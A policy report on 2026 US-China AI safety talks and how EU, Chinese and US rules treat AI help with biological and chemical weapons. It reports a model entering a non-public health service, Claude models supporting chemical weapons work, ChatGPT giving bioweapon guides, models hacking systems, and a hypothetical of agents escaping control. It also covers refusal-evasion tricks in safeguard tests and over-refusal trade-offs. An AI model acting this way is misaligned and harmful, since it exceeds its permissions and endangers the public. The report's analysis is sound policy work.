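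In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that "AI-fueled terrorist attacks" could endanger both the United States and China. They also thought substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon, because both governments see AI as central to their economic and military competition.

The summit's other security result was an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. Days later, a journalist asked Guo whether the AI dialogue was enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that China wanted to keep talking to the United States but stood by the UN as the main channel, as it had in Geneva.

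### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent describes the channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. The two governments were still setting it up in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they had not said publicly who would staff it, what they would have to report, or what either side should do after a warning.

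Treasury officials and trade negotiators have handled most of the talks on AI between the United States and China this year, but acting on a warning about a pathogen would require someone on each side who understands the biology, can be reached at any hour, and knows which laboratory or health agency to call. Both sides would also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country.

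Without a threshold, neither government knows which incidents it should report to the other. OpenAI disclosed that during internal training in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident involved an American model and crossed a border, but it did not harm China. Washington might reasonably see no need to tell Beijing, while Beijing might still want to know that an American model had done this.

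Weapons assistance would be even harder to classify. Suppose an American developer notices that a customer in a third country has spent three weeks asking its model why a dangerous bacterium will not grow. Nobody has been hurt, and the customer may be a legitimate scientist. The company might close the account without telling the government. If the government found out, warning Beijing could reveal how American companies monitor their users and which questions their filters miss. Yet a warning may be most useful at this point, because the customer might next open an account with a Chinese developer.

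Without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could also mistake a technical failure for an attack, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Suppose Beijing reports that AI agents have escaped a Chinese company's control and are breaking into American power companies. Washington could ask for help in shutting the agents down, or suspect that the warning is cover for a deliberate attack. If the two governments had agreed on a procedure in advance, such as handing over the agents' access keys within an hour, Beijing could follow it and give Washington some evidence that the warning was genuine.

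LaRoche points to crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, which also began with a channel and few rules. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree until 1971 on a list of events that required a warning. These included unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation and the detection of unidentified objects by missile warning systems. The AI channel could develop in the same way, and its list could one day include attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon.

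But a nuclear accident involves a government's own weapons, so the government will normally know about it. Private companies run most of the AI models in question and see the evidence first, so neither government can pass on a warning unless its companies report the problem. The channel also relies on each side to report its own failures, so even a well-staffed version would not let one government check whether the other's developers follow a rule. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but thinks distrust could hinder even those.

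### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out American hopes for the next summit in a speech in New York on 10 November, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to protect both countries from common dangers and to keep either from misreading the other. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Reuters did not report the aim he had given in May, keeping models from non-state actors. An exchange about testing might still have covered it, because a government has to test a model to judge whether it would help a terrorist. China's public summary of the dialogue listed none of these subjects, according to EconoTimes.

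Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese embassy in Washington, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The embassy's account contains no specific new rules, according to the summary in News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

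Trump sounded more willing to accept rules than in September. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted a live interview from Shenzhen in which he told Fox News that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It adds that Trump described a strong shared interest in super intelligence but gave no definitions. The guardrails could concern help with weapons, tests before release, or the human control that Xi keeps mentioning. Until somebody specifies them, they do not meet the first test of substance, which is whether both powers name the same line.

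Trump also told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management. The two presidents' positions may be less opposed than Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests, since Trump could accept a few rules agreed directly with Xi and still reject any written by an international body. If so, a bilateral deal on the weapons-assistance red line would be more likely than a UN one, although China prefers the UN.

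The most specific result became public a day later. Back in the United States, Bessent told the television network CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Reuters report, which appeared as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes three versions of the rule:

1. Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
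2. SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

These three versions would allow different things. Some ships carry defences that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a human would react too slowly. The first version would forbid that unless a human took part in each decision to fire, while the second would probably allow it, since destroying one missile is hardly a major action. If a general ordered an invasion and a thousand drones then picked their own targets for a week, the third version would allow it, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The second might not, depending on what "autonomous" means. Bessent was speaking on television, so the differences may be accidental, but the interview doesn't make clear which rule Trump and Xi accepted.

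The Shenzhen understanding is also less well documented than the one from Lima. In 2024 both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. This time the detail comes from an American official, while the Chinese embassy reported only Xi's general call for human control, which covers civilian AI as well as weapons. Bessent's account is still plausible, because China had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons and at least one prominent Chinese expert had proposed extending it. But until Beijing publishes something similar, it is safer to call this an American report of an agreement.

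Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. In the same interview, he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met. People who think Chinese models are dangerous have good reason to want safeguards in them, but Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome a safety rule if its American supporters present China's AI industry as the threat.

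### Where terrorists and biological weapons appear

The table separates what both governments announced from what only one of them did.

| Meeting | Announced by both | Announced by one side only | Terrorists or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on AI | – | Not named |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Constructive talks | US: concern about misuse, including by China. China: protest against US restrictions | Not named |
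| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | Not named |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI | US: talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors | "Non-state actors", in Bessent's words only |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; an incident channel | US: the name "super intelligence". China: Xi's offer to prevent "misuse and abuse" jointly | Not named |
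| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Interest in working together on AI safety | US: human involvement in military decisions. China: Xi's call for human control | Not named |

No AI commitment that both governments have published mentions terrorists, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Only the Lima understanding mentions nuclear weapons, and it concerns the two countries' own arsenals. Bessent's phrase from May covers terrorists but mentions no weapon, and it could also apply to hackers. The idea that AI must not help terrorists make a biological weapon comes instead from analysts, scientists and the statement that ministers adopted in Seoul in 2024 without China.

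The record is limited evidence of what the governments think, because diplomats leave sensitive subjects out of readouts. R. David Edelman, the American participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, doubted that presidents could easily discuss AI and bioterrorism. The two sides may have discussed the subject privately, but an AI developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco would not know what a private understanding required.

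### What comes next

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up much of their time, since according to AsiaOne they still have to complete tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each country and decide what happens to their tariff truce. The G20's own declaration seems unlikely to include a rule on AI, because the United States is the host and in September urged the other members to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation.

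It is also unclear whether the two governments have held the dialogue again. They had promised an exchange in November, but two days before the Shenzhen summit they had not announced a separate date. They may have counted the presidents' meeting as the exchange. If so, the technical experts who would have to define weapons assistance, or decide which incidents to report, have not yet held their own session.

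## Do US, Chinese and European rules draw the same line?

Governments can forbid something at home without a treaty, so if the United States, China and the European Union had each written the same limit on weapons assistance into their own rules, the lack of a joint announcement would matter much less. On paper, they share the worry. GCSP describes policymakers in very different political systems as "circling the same short list of dangers", and puts AI help with biological and chemical weapons second, after cyberattacks.

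The US, Chinese and European rules are much less alike than the worries behind them. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. California makes large developers publish their own limits and keep to them, while the US federal government relies on developers' promises. Chinese officials have described the danger of AI help with weapons of mass destruction in some detail, but China's binding rules cover illegal content in general.

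### What the documents had in common in 2024

The most systematic comparison comes from Siddiqui and colleagues. Jay Kimmel drew on their suggested topics when surveying experts. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and technical reports on new models. They read each one line by line in the original language, extracted 430 passages and tagged them by the risk or remedy discussed. Two of the researchers then graded the overlap between the Chinese and American documents on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant that there were also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of it diverged.

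The researchers rated the overlap "strong" for only two risks: that users are told too little about the systems they use, and that the systems are unreliable. They did not grade weapons misuse separately, but included it in a wider category, "dangerous capabilities", with hacking, mass persuasion and self-replication. They rated the overlap on that category moderate, the same as for bias and discrimination. Within it, they call the overlap on CBRN weapons "quite strong", which is higher than the rating for the whole category but not clearly higher than the ratings for more routine subjects like reliability.

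Even "quite strong" seems an overstatement, because the Chinese evidence was thin. In 2024 a draft safety standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but the committee removed this from a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Yu Xiaohui heads, tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

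That filing choice reflects a difference in approach. A tester looking for illegal content checks whether the model gives a forbidden answer. The American documents focused on uplift, meaning how much the model helps someone build a weapon. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents but helps a user fix an unnamed chemical process that produces one would pass the content test and fail the uplift test.

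The American evidence is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and the study relies heavily on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order was the study's clearest American text on weapons misuse, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. By then, the clearest Chinese text no longer contained the relevant words.

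The US and China agreed less about remedies than about risks. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap on testing models and on outside audits, but weak overlap on risk assessment, disclosure and liability, all of which a weapons rule would probably need. They left out US state laws such as California's and did not cover Europe. All three systems have changed a good deal since the study.

### The European Union

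The EU's AI Act treats AI help with weapons of mass destruction as a "systemic risk" that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce. The Act bans some other uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban this one. Its preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as an example of systemic risk, including lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using such weapons. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold.

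The Act's articles give little guidance on how to assess such a risk, but developers can turn to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the Commission. One of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio, had signed the Beijing red lines 16 months earlier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the safety chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

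On CBRN, the Code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do. It applies to every stage from designing a weapon to using it. "Malicious actors" could include governments as well as terrorist groups, and the Code also covers accidents.

In practice a developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. It decides in advance what level of risk it would consider unacceptable.
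2. It tests the model and estimates the risk.
3. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, as often as necessary.
4. It releases the model only once it judges the risk acceptable, and explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The first step is the weak point because each developer decides how much help is too much. The Code requires developers to use measurable levels and justify them, but it sets no common figure.

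The Code is also voluntary. Developers that sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while others must convince the Commission by other means. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese developer. The Act itself binds any company that offers a large enough model in the EU, whether or not the company signed the Code.

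Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and require safeguards. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Failing to assess or reduce the risk is a breach even if nobody has built a weapon. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

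The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore avoids the problem with the Beijing scientists' wording, which would have covered governments' own weapons laboratories.

### China

The clearest official Chinese statement is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework warns of losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because models learn from vast collections of text that include the basic theory behind these weapons. Without effective controls, it says, extremists and terrorists could learn to design, make and use them, and existing arms control systems could stop working.

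This closely matches the fear that American and European officials express, and it is broader than most Western texts because it includes missiles. It is also official, unlike the scientists' statements, and is strong evidence that Beijing sees the danger.

The passage treats the danger mainly as a leak of knowledge. The framework's first version, from September 2024, came closer to the idea of uplift by warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need. It asked developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training material. This makes sense if the danger is a leak, but it helps less with a model that can look things up as it answers or has learned enough ordinary chemistry to work out the rest.

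The framework has no legal force and sets no threshold or penalties. Its influence is indirect, since Chinese regulators and standards committees use such documents to decide what to work on next.

China has binding rules for chatbots. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, companies may not offer the public a service that generates content endangering national security or promoting terrorism, among much else. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. A company that discovers illegal output must promptly stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Regulators can suspend the service or impose fines under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose maximum fine rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in January 2026.

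These powers are considerable, and instructions for a nerve agent would surely count as illegal content. But the measures do not mention weapons of mass destruction. The standard that companies use to prepare for registration lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, but not weapons assistance as such. Testers give the model a sample of questions it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

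The pass mark may be good enough for most illegal content, but it could be a poor guide for weapons. If a model answered one forbidden question in 20, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer, assuming each attempt were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may guard weapons questions better than the rest. Still, a regulator could not tell from the pass mark whether a model gives a novice significant help.

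China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains its first article on AI. The article calls for better ethical rules, risk assessment and supervision, but does not mention weapons. It could later serve as a legal basis for a more specific rule.

The most detailed Chinese treatment is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework uses "red line" for an outcome that developers should never accept, and "yellow line" for an early warning that a model is getting close. The areas with such lines include biological threats, hacking, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and limit who can use the model. If the model crosses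 a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

Nearly all of this resembles the EU Code, from the thresholds set in advance to the repeated tests. The similarity shows that Chinese and Western specialists can write almost the same rule. But Chinese regulators have not required anyone to follow the Chinese version. Also, Concordia AI's business is explaining international AI safety to Chinese developers and Chinese AI safety to people abroad, so some of the resemblance is deliberate.

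### The United States

No US federal law limits how much an AI model may help someone build a weapon. *Winning the Race* (2025), the U.S. government's AI Action Plan, is the closest thing to a federal policy. It acknowledges that the most powerful systems may create new national security risks, including in the development of CBRN weapons and explosives, and assigns most of the work of responding to the government itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is to work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. Federally funded institutions are to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

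CAISI and its predecessor have tested models under voluntary agreements with developers since 2024, but CAISI cannot block a release over what it finds. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national policy framework for Congress to turn into law. However, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes federal safety legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

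California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 centers on *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of several listed types, such as a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The law excludes information that is already publicly available from other sources in much the same form, which builds the idea of uplift into the definition. It also excludes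 lawful activity by the federal government.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including its own thresholds. Each time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in refers to the law.

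SB 53 does not require a company to choose a sensible threshold, and it does not allow the state to stop a release. A developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, though journalists, customers and investors could read what it had promised. The law also may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

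At federal level, the newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads or representatives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, exactly a year after California's governor signed SB 53. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed for Elon Musk's xAI, are the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

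1. Controls inside each company monitor what its models can do, including risks involving hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

An American president and the leading American developers both accepted a text that includes biological and chemical threats. The companies agreed to watch for these threats but did not say how much help from a model would be too much. Mascellino's summary does not mention nuclear weapons. It gives as much attention to models that hack other systems as to biological and chemical threats, after several signatories disclosed such hacking incidents.

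The Accord also has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that companies face no stated consequences for ignoring it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start.

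The AI companies' commitments were given deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. These dates make it easier to see whether the companies are doing what they promised, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

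### The lines side by side

| Text | Weapons covered | Whose misuse counts | Threshold of help | Duty imposed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | CBRN | Any malicious actor; also accidents | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater harm; developer sets the level | Assess and reduce the risk; under the Code, release only if acceptable | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
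| China's Framework 2.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | Extremists and terrorists | None | None in law | None |
| China's 2023 measures | None named | Any user | Any illegal content | Security assessment and registration; stop and report illegal output | Fines; suspension of the service |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Biological, among its red lines | Malicious users | Yellow line as a warning, red line as the limit | Voluntary: limit access at yellow, suspend at red | None |
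| California's SB 53 | CBRN | Anyone, apart from lawful federal activity | "Expert-level assistance" in a disaster above a set size | Publish a framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Biological, chemical | Not specified | None | Voluntary: monitor, audit, report to the board | None |

Biological weapons are the only kind that every text in the table would cover in some way, though the 2023 Chinese measures would do so only because weapon instructions are illegal content. The EU, Californian and Framework 2.0 texts include nuclear weapons, but the Accord does not. If American and Chinese negotiators wanted to build on what both governments have already written, they would probably start with keeping biological and chemical weapons from terrorists.

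They would still have to agree on the threshold. A model might guide a novice through the routine parts of making a pathogen, at about the level of a good university student. That may significantly lower the barriers, so a European developer should worry. But the help is arguably not "expert-level", so a Californian developer might conclude that the law does not require it to do anything. Neither of the Chinese government's texts gives a figure. California's definition also depends on the scale of the harm. The sarin attack in Tokyo killed 14 people, so a similar attack would meet the definition only if enough others were seriously hurt or the damage were great enough.

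In both Europe and California, companies also set their own numerical thresholds. One developer might hold back a model that doubles a novice's chance of success, while another might wait until a model makes success five times as likely. Both could comply with SB 53, but in Europe the Commission could tell the laxer company to tighten its threshold.

The European and Californian rules do not cover most specialised biological design tools, because these take far less computing power to train than large chatbots. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats these tools and the biological data they rely on as separate problems from general-purpose models and makes separate recommendations for them.

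### One case under three systems

Three hypothetical developers, in Paris, Hangzhou and San Francisco, each have yearly revenue of $20 billion and plan to release a large chatbot in March 2027. In February, all three learn from tests that novices using their model are four times as likely to succeed at harmless tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon as novices using only the internet. Nobody outside the companies knows about these results.

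The Paris developer has signed the Code, so it must compare the result with the limits it set in advance. A fourfold increase would very likely exceed them. The developer would then have to add safeguards and test again, and could not release the model until it judged the risk acceptable. Its report to the AI Office is due when it releases the model, not a set time after the test, though the Code allows up to 15 working days more if the developer submits an interim version. If the company releases the model without fixing the problem, the Commission can have the model withdrawn and fine the company up to $600 million.

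No binding rule required the company in Hangzhou to run this test. It must, however, complete a security assessment and register before it opens the chatbot to the Chinese public. An official who knew about the result could hold up the registration for as long as necessary, which might stop the release faster than the Commission could. But the company has no clear duty to report the result, and an official who looked only at how often the model refuses forbidden questions might approve the registration. If the company chose to follow the Shanghai framework, it would restrict or suspend the model, depending on which line the model had crossed.

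The San Francisco developer has signed the Accord, so by February it should have its internal team, auditor and minimum standards in place. Someone inside the company should then make sure that it deals with the problem and that the board hears about it. The Accord sets no deadline for this and does not forbid the release. CAISI may find the same problem if the company shares the model, but it can only advise.

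Under SB 53, the answer depends on the company's published framework. If the company promised to hold back any model that gives novices this much help, it must do so, and breaking the promise could cost it up to $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of its yearly revenue. If the framework permits the release, the company can release the model as long as it publishes a summary of its risk assessment at the same time. A worrying test result is not by itself a "critical safety incident", so the company would not have to report it within California's deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. If the company also wants European customers, however, it has to satisfy the Commission, as its competitor in Paris does.

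Suppose all three companies add filters, and new tests show that novices do no better with the chatbot than with the internet. All three are then allowed to release it. If they also want to publish the model's weights, users could remove the filters. The Code requires safeguards to withstand that kind of tampering, so the Paris developer would need to remove the dangerous ability from the model or keep the weights private. The San Francisco developer would have to consult its own framework. China's 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they probably don't apply if the Hangzhou developer posts the weights for foreigners to download. The Commission could order the Hangzhou model off the European market, but that wouldn't remove a copy a terrorist had already downloaded.

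## Do developers on each side keep to the line?

Leading American developers refuse dangerous biology questions more often than Chinese developers do, and publish more about how they do it. But companies within each country differ widely, and part of the gap between the countries comes from how Chinese companies release their models. Few laws specify how much help is too much, so companies' voluntary practices are some of the best evidence of whether both sides observe the same line.

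### What developers have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were separate from the ministers' statement. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory at the time. The others included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI from the United States and Mistral from France. Each company promised to decide in advance which risks from its models would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework setting these out before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its own threshold.

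That last promise is the closest thing to a red line that American, Chinese and European developers have all signed. But each company set its own thresholds, as developers still do under the European and Californian rules. Zhipu and Mistral missed the Paris deadline.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about how their models work. Most of these practices are familiar at American AI companies. But the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company could find in testing that its model can guide a novice to a nerve agent, release it anyway and still claim to have kept the Chinese commitments.

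The American frameworks are more specific about weapons. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model with that rating needs extra safeguards before release. Google DeepMind (2026) describes four steps for its models: working out how someone might use them to cause harm, testing for those risks, adding safeguards and monitoring use.

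Anthropic has moved its line as its models have improved. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company explains that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Their safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models. It released Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards, which also restrict many research questions with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

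Companies can also loosen their rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A ban on helping terrorists is much easier to keep than a ban on selling to armies, because no company wants terrorists' business. But the safeguards that enforce it cost money and annoy customers, and a company could quietly weaken them.

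### What they disclose

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways" in new tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A model that recognises such a project should not help at all, though help this small may not bring anyone materially closer to a weapon and so may not count as weapons assistance. The public knows about the failure because Anthropic tested for it and published the result.

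Z.ai disclosed much less about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it released in June 2026. It reported that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks but published no safeguard benchmark results, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). By then, Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, the Chinese industry commitments and the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Few developers have signed more, so Z.ai's signatures are a poor guide to what it discloses.

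Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, by a former American diplomat, generalises from such cases and argues that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation, "but Chinese developers do neither". That gives American developers too much credit. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The company lowered that rating in the autumn, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's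 release.

Outside experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate" and potentially usable in a mass-casualty attack, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and no US law required it to. Some of the users may only have been testing the chatbot, and it is unclear how much the answers added to what a determined person could find elsewhere. But OpenAI's staff thought the model was giving novices the kind of help that the company's framework is meant to prevent.

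According to the same investigation, OpenAI executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. The worry is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot receives a million biology questions, 100 of them from people trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches 95 of those 100 and wrongly blocks only 1% of the rest will also block 9,999 harmless questions, which is more than 99% of all the questions it blocks.

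According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, developers have responded to this problem either by building models that decline whenever a request is in doubt, or by trusting users and building models that refuse very little. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a bioengineer describes the "daily experience" of using frontier models as "one of frustration". LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has a commercial reason to want fewer refusals, but refusals do hinder legitimate research. A developer whose models refuse often also loses business when researchers switch to a competitor.

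### What independent tests found

The most direct comparison of American and Chinese models on biology is the July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biology questions and measured how often it answered and how much relevant detail it gave. It also tested the safeguards of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and of the American models GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

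GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the questions than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American models, and in more detail. It held up moderately well against publicly known tricks for getting round refusals, and those tricks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a model that gave useless instructions could look as dangerous as one that gave good ones.

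GLM-5.2's greater willingness to answer matters more because it also seems to know a lot of science. It scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. This doesn't show that it could guide somebody through laboratory work, which is much harder than answering multiple-choice questions.

In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved developing a cyberattack tool without stating one. Refusals can therefore depend on wording, and a refusal rate measured with blunt questions may overstate how well a model would resist a careful user.

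The biology comparison has a further limitation. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without extra filters, as a person who downloaded them could. It warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own online services might give different results. Its safeguard tests therefore covered only two of four possible combinations:

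| | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's service, with its filters | Tested | Not tested |
| Downloaded, without extra filters | Not tested | Tested |

This is a fair test of what a terrorist could get from each model, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the developer's country and how much from the method of release. To separate the two, CAISI would have to put the same questions to an American open-weight model and to Z.ai's own chatbot.

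CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to a government that wants American AI to beat Chinese AI. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* links an earlier CAISI evaluation to the US AI Action Plan, which aims both to assess foreign models and to secure American leadership. Politics may also affect what CAISI publishes. The former diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings then stayed inside the government. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, objects in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* that CAISI has stopped publishing results on how models manipulate their outputs. CAISI does report findings that favour Z.ai, though, and describes its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them.

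Moonshot released a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing it, which makes American bias less of a concern, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on hacking. The assessment found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, as Khanna's letter notes. K3 was also the first Chinese model the British institute had assessed individually. Government evidence on Chinese models is therefore much thinner than on American ones, especially in biology.

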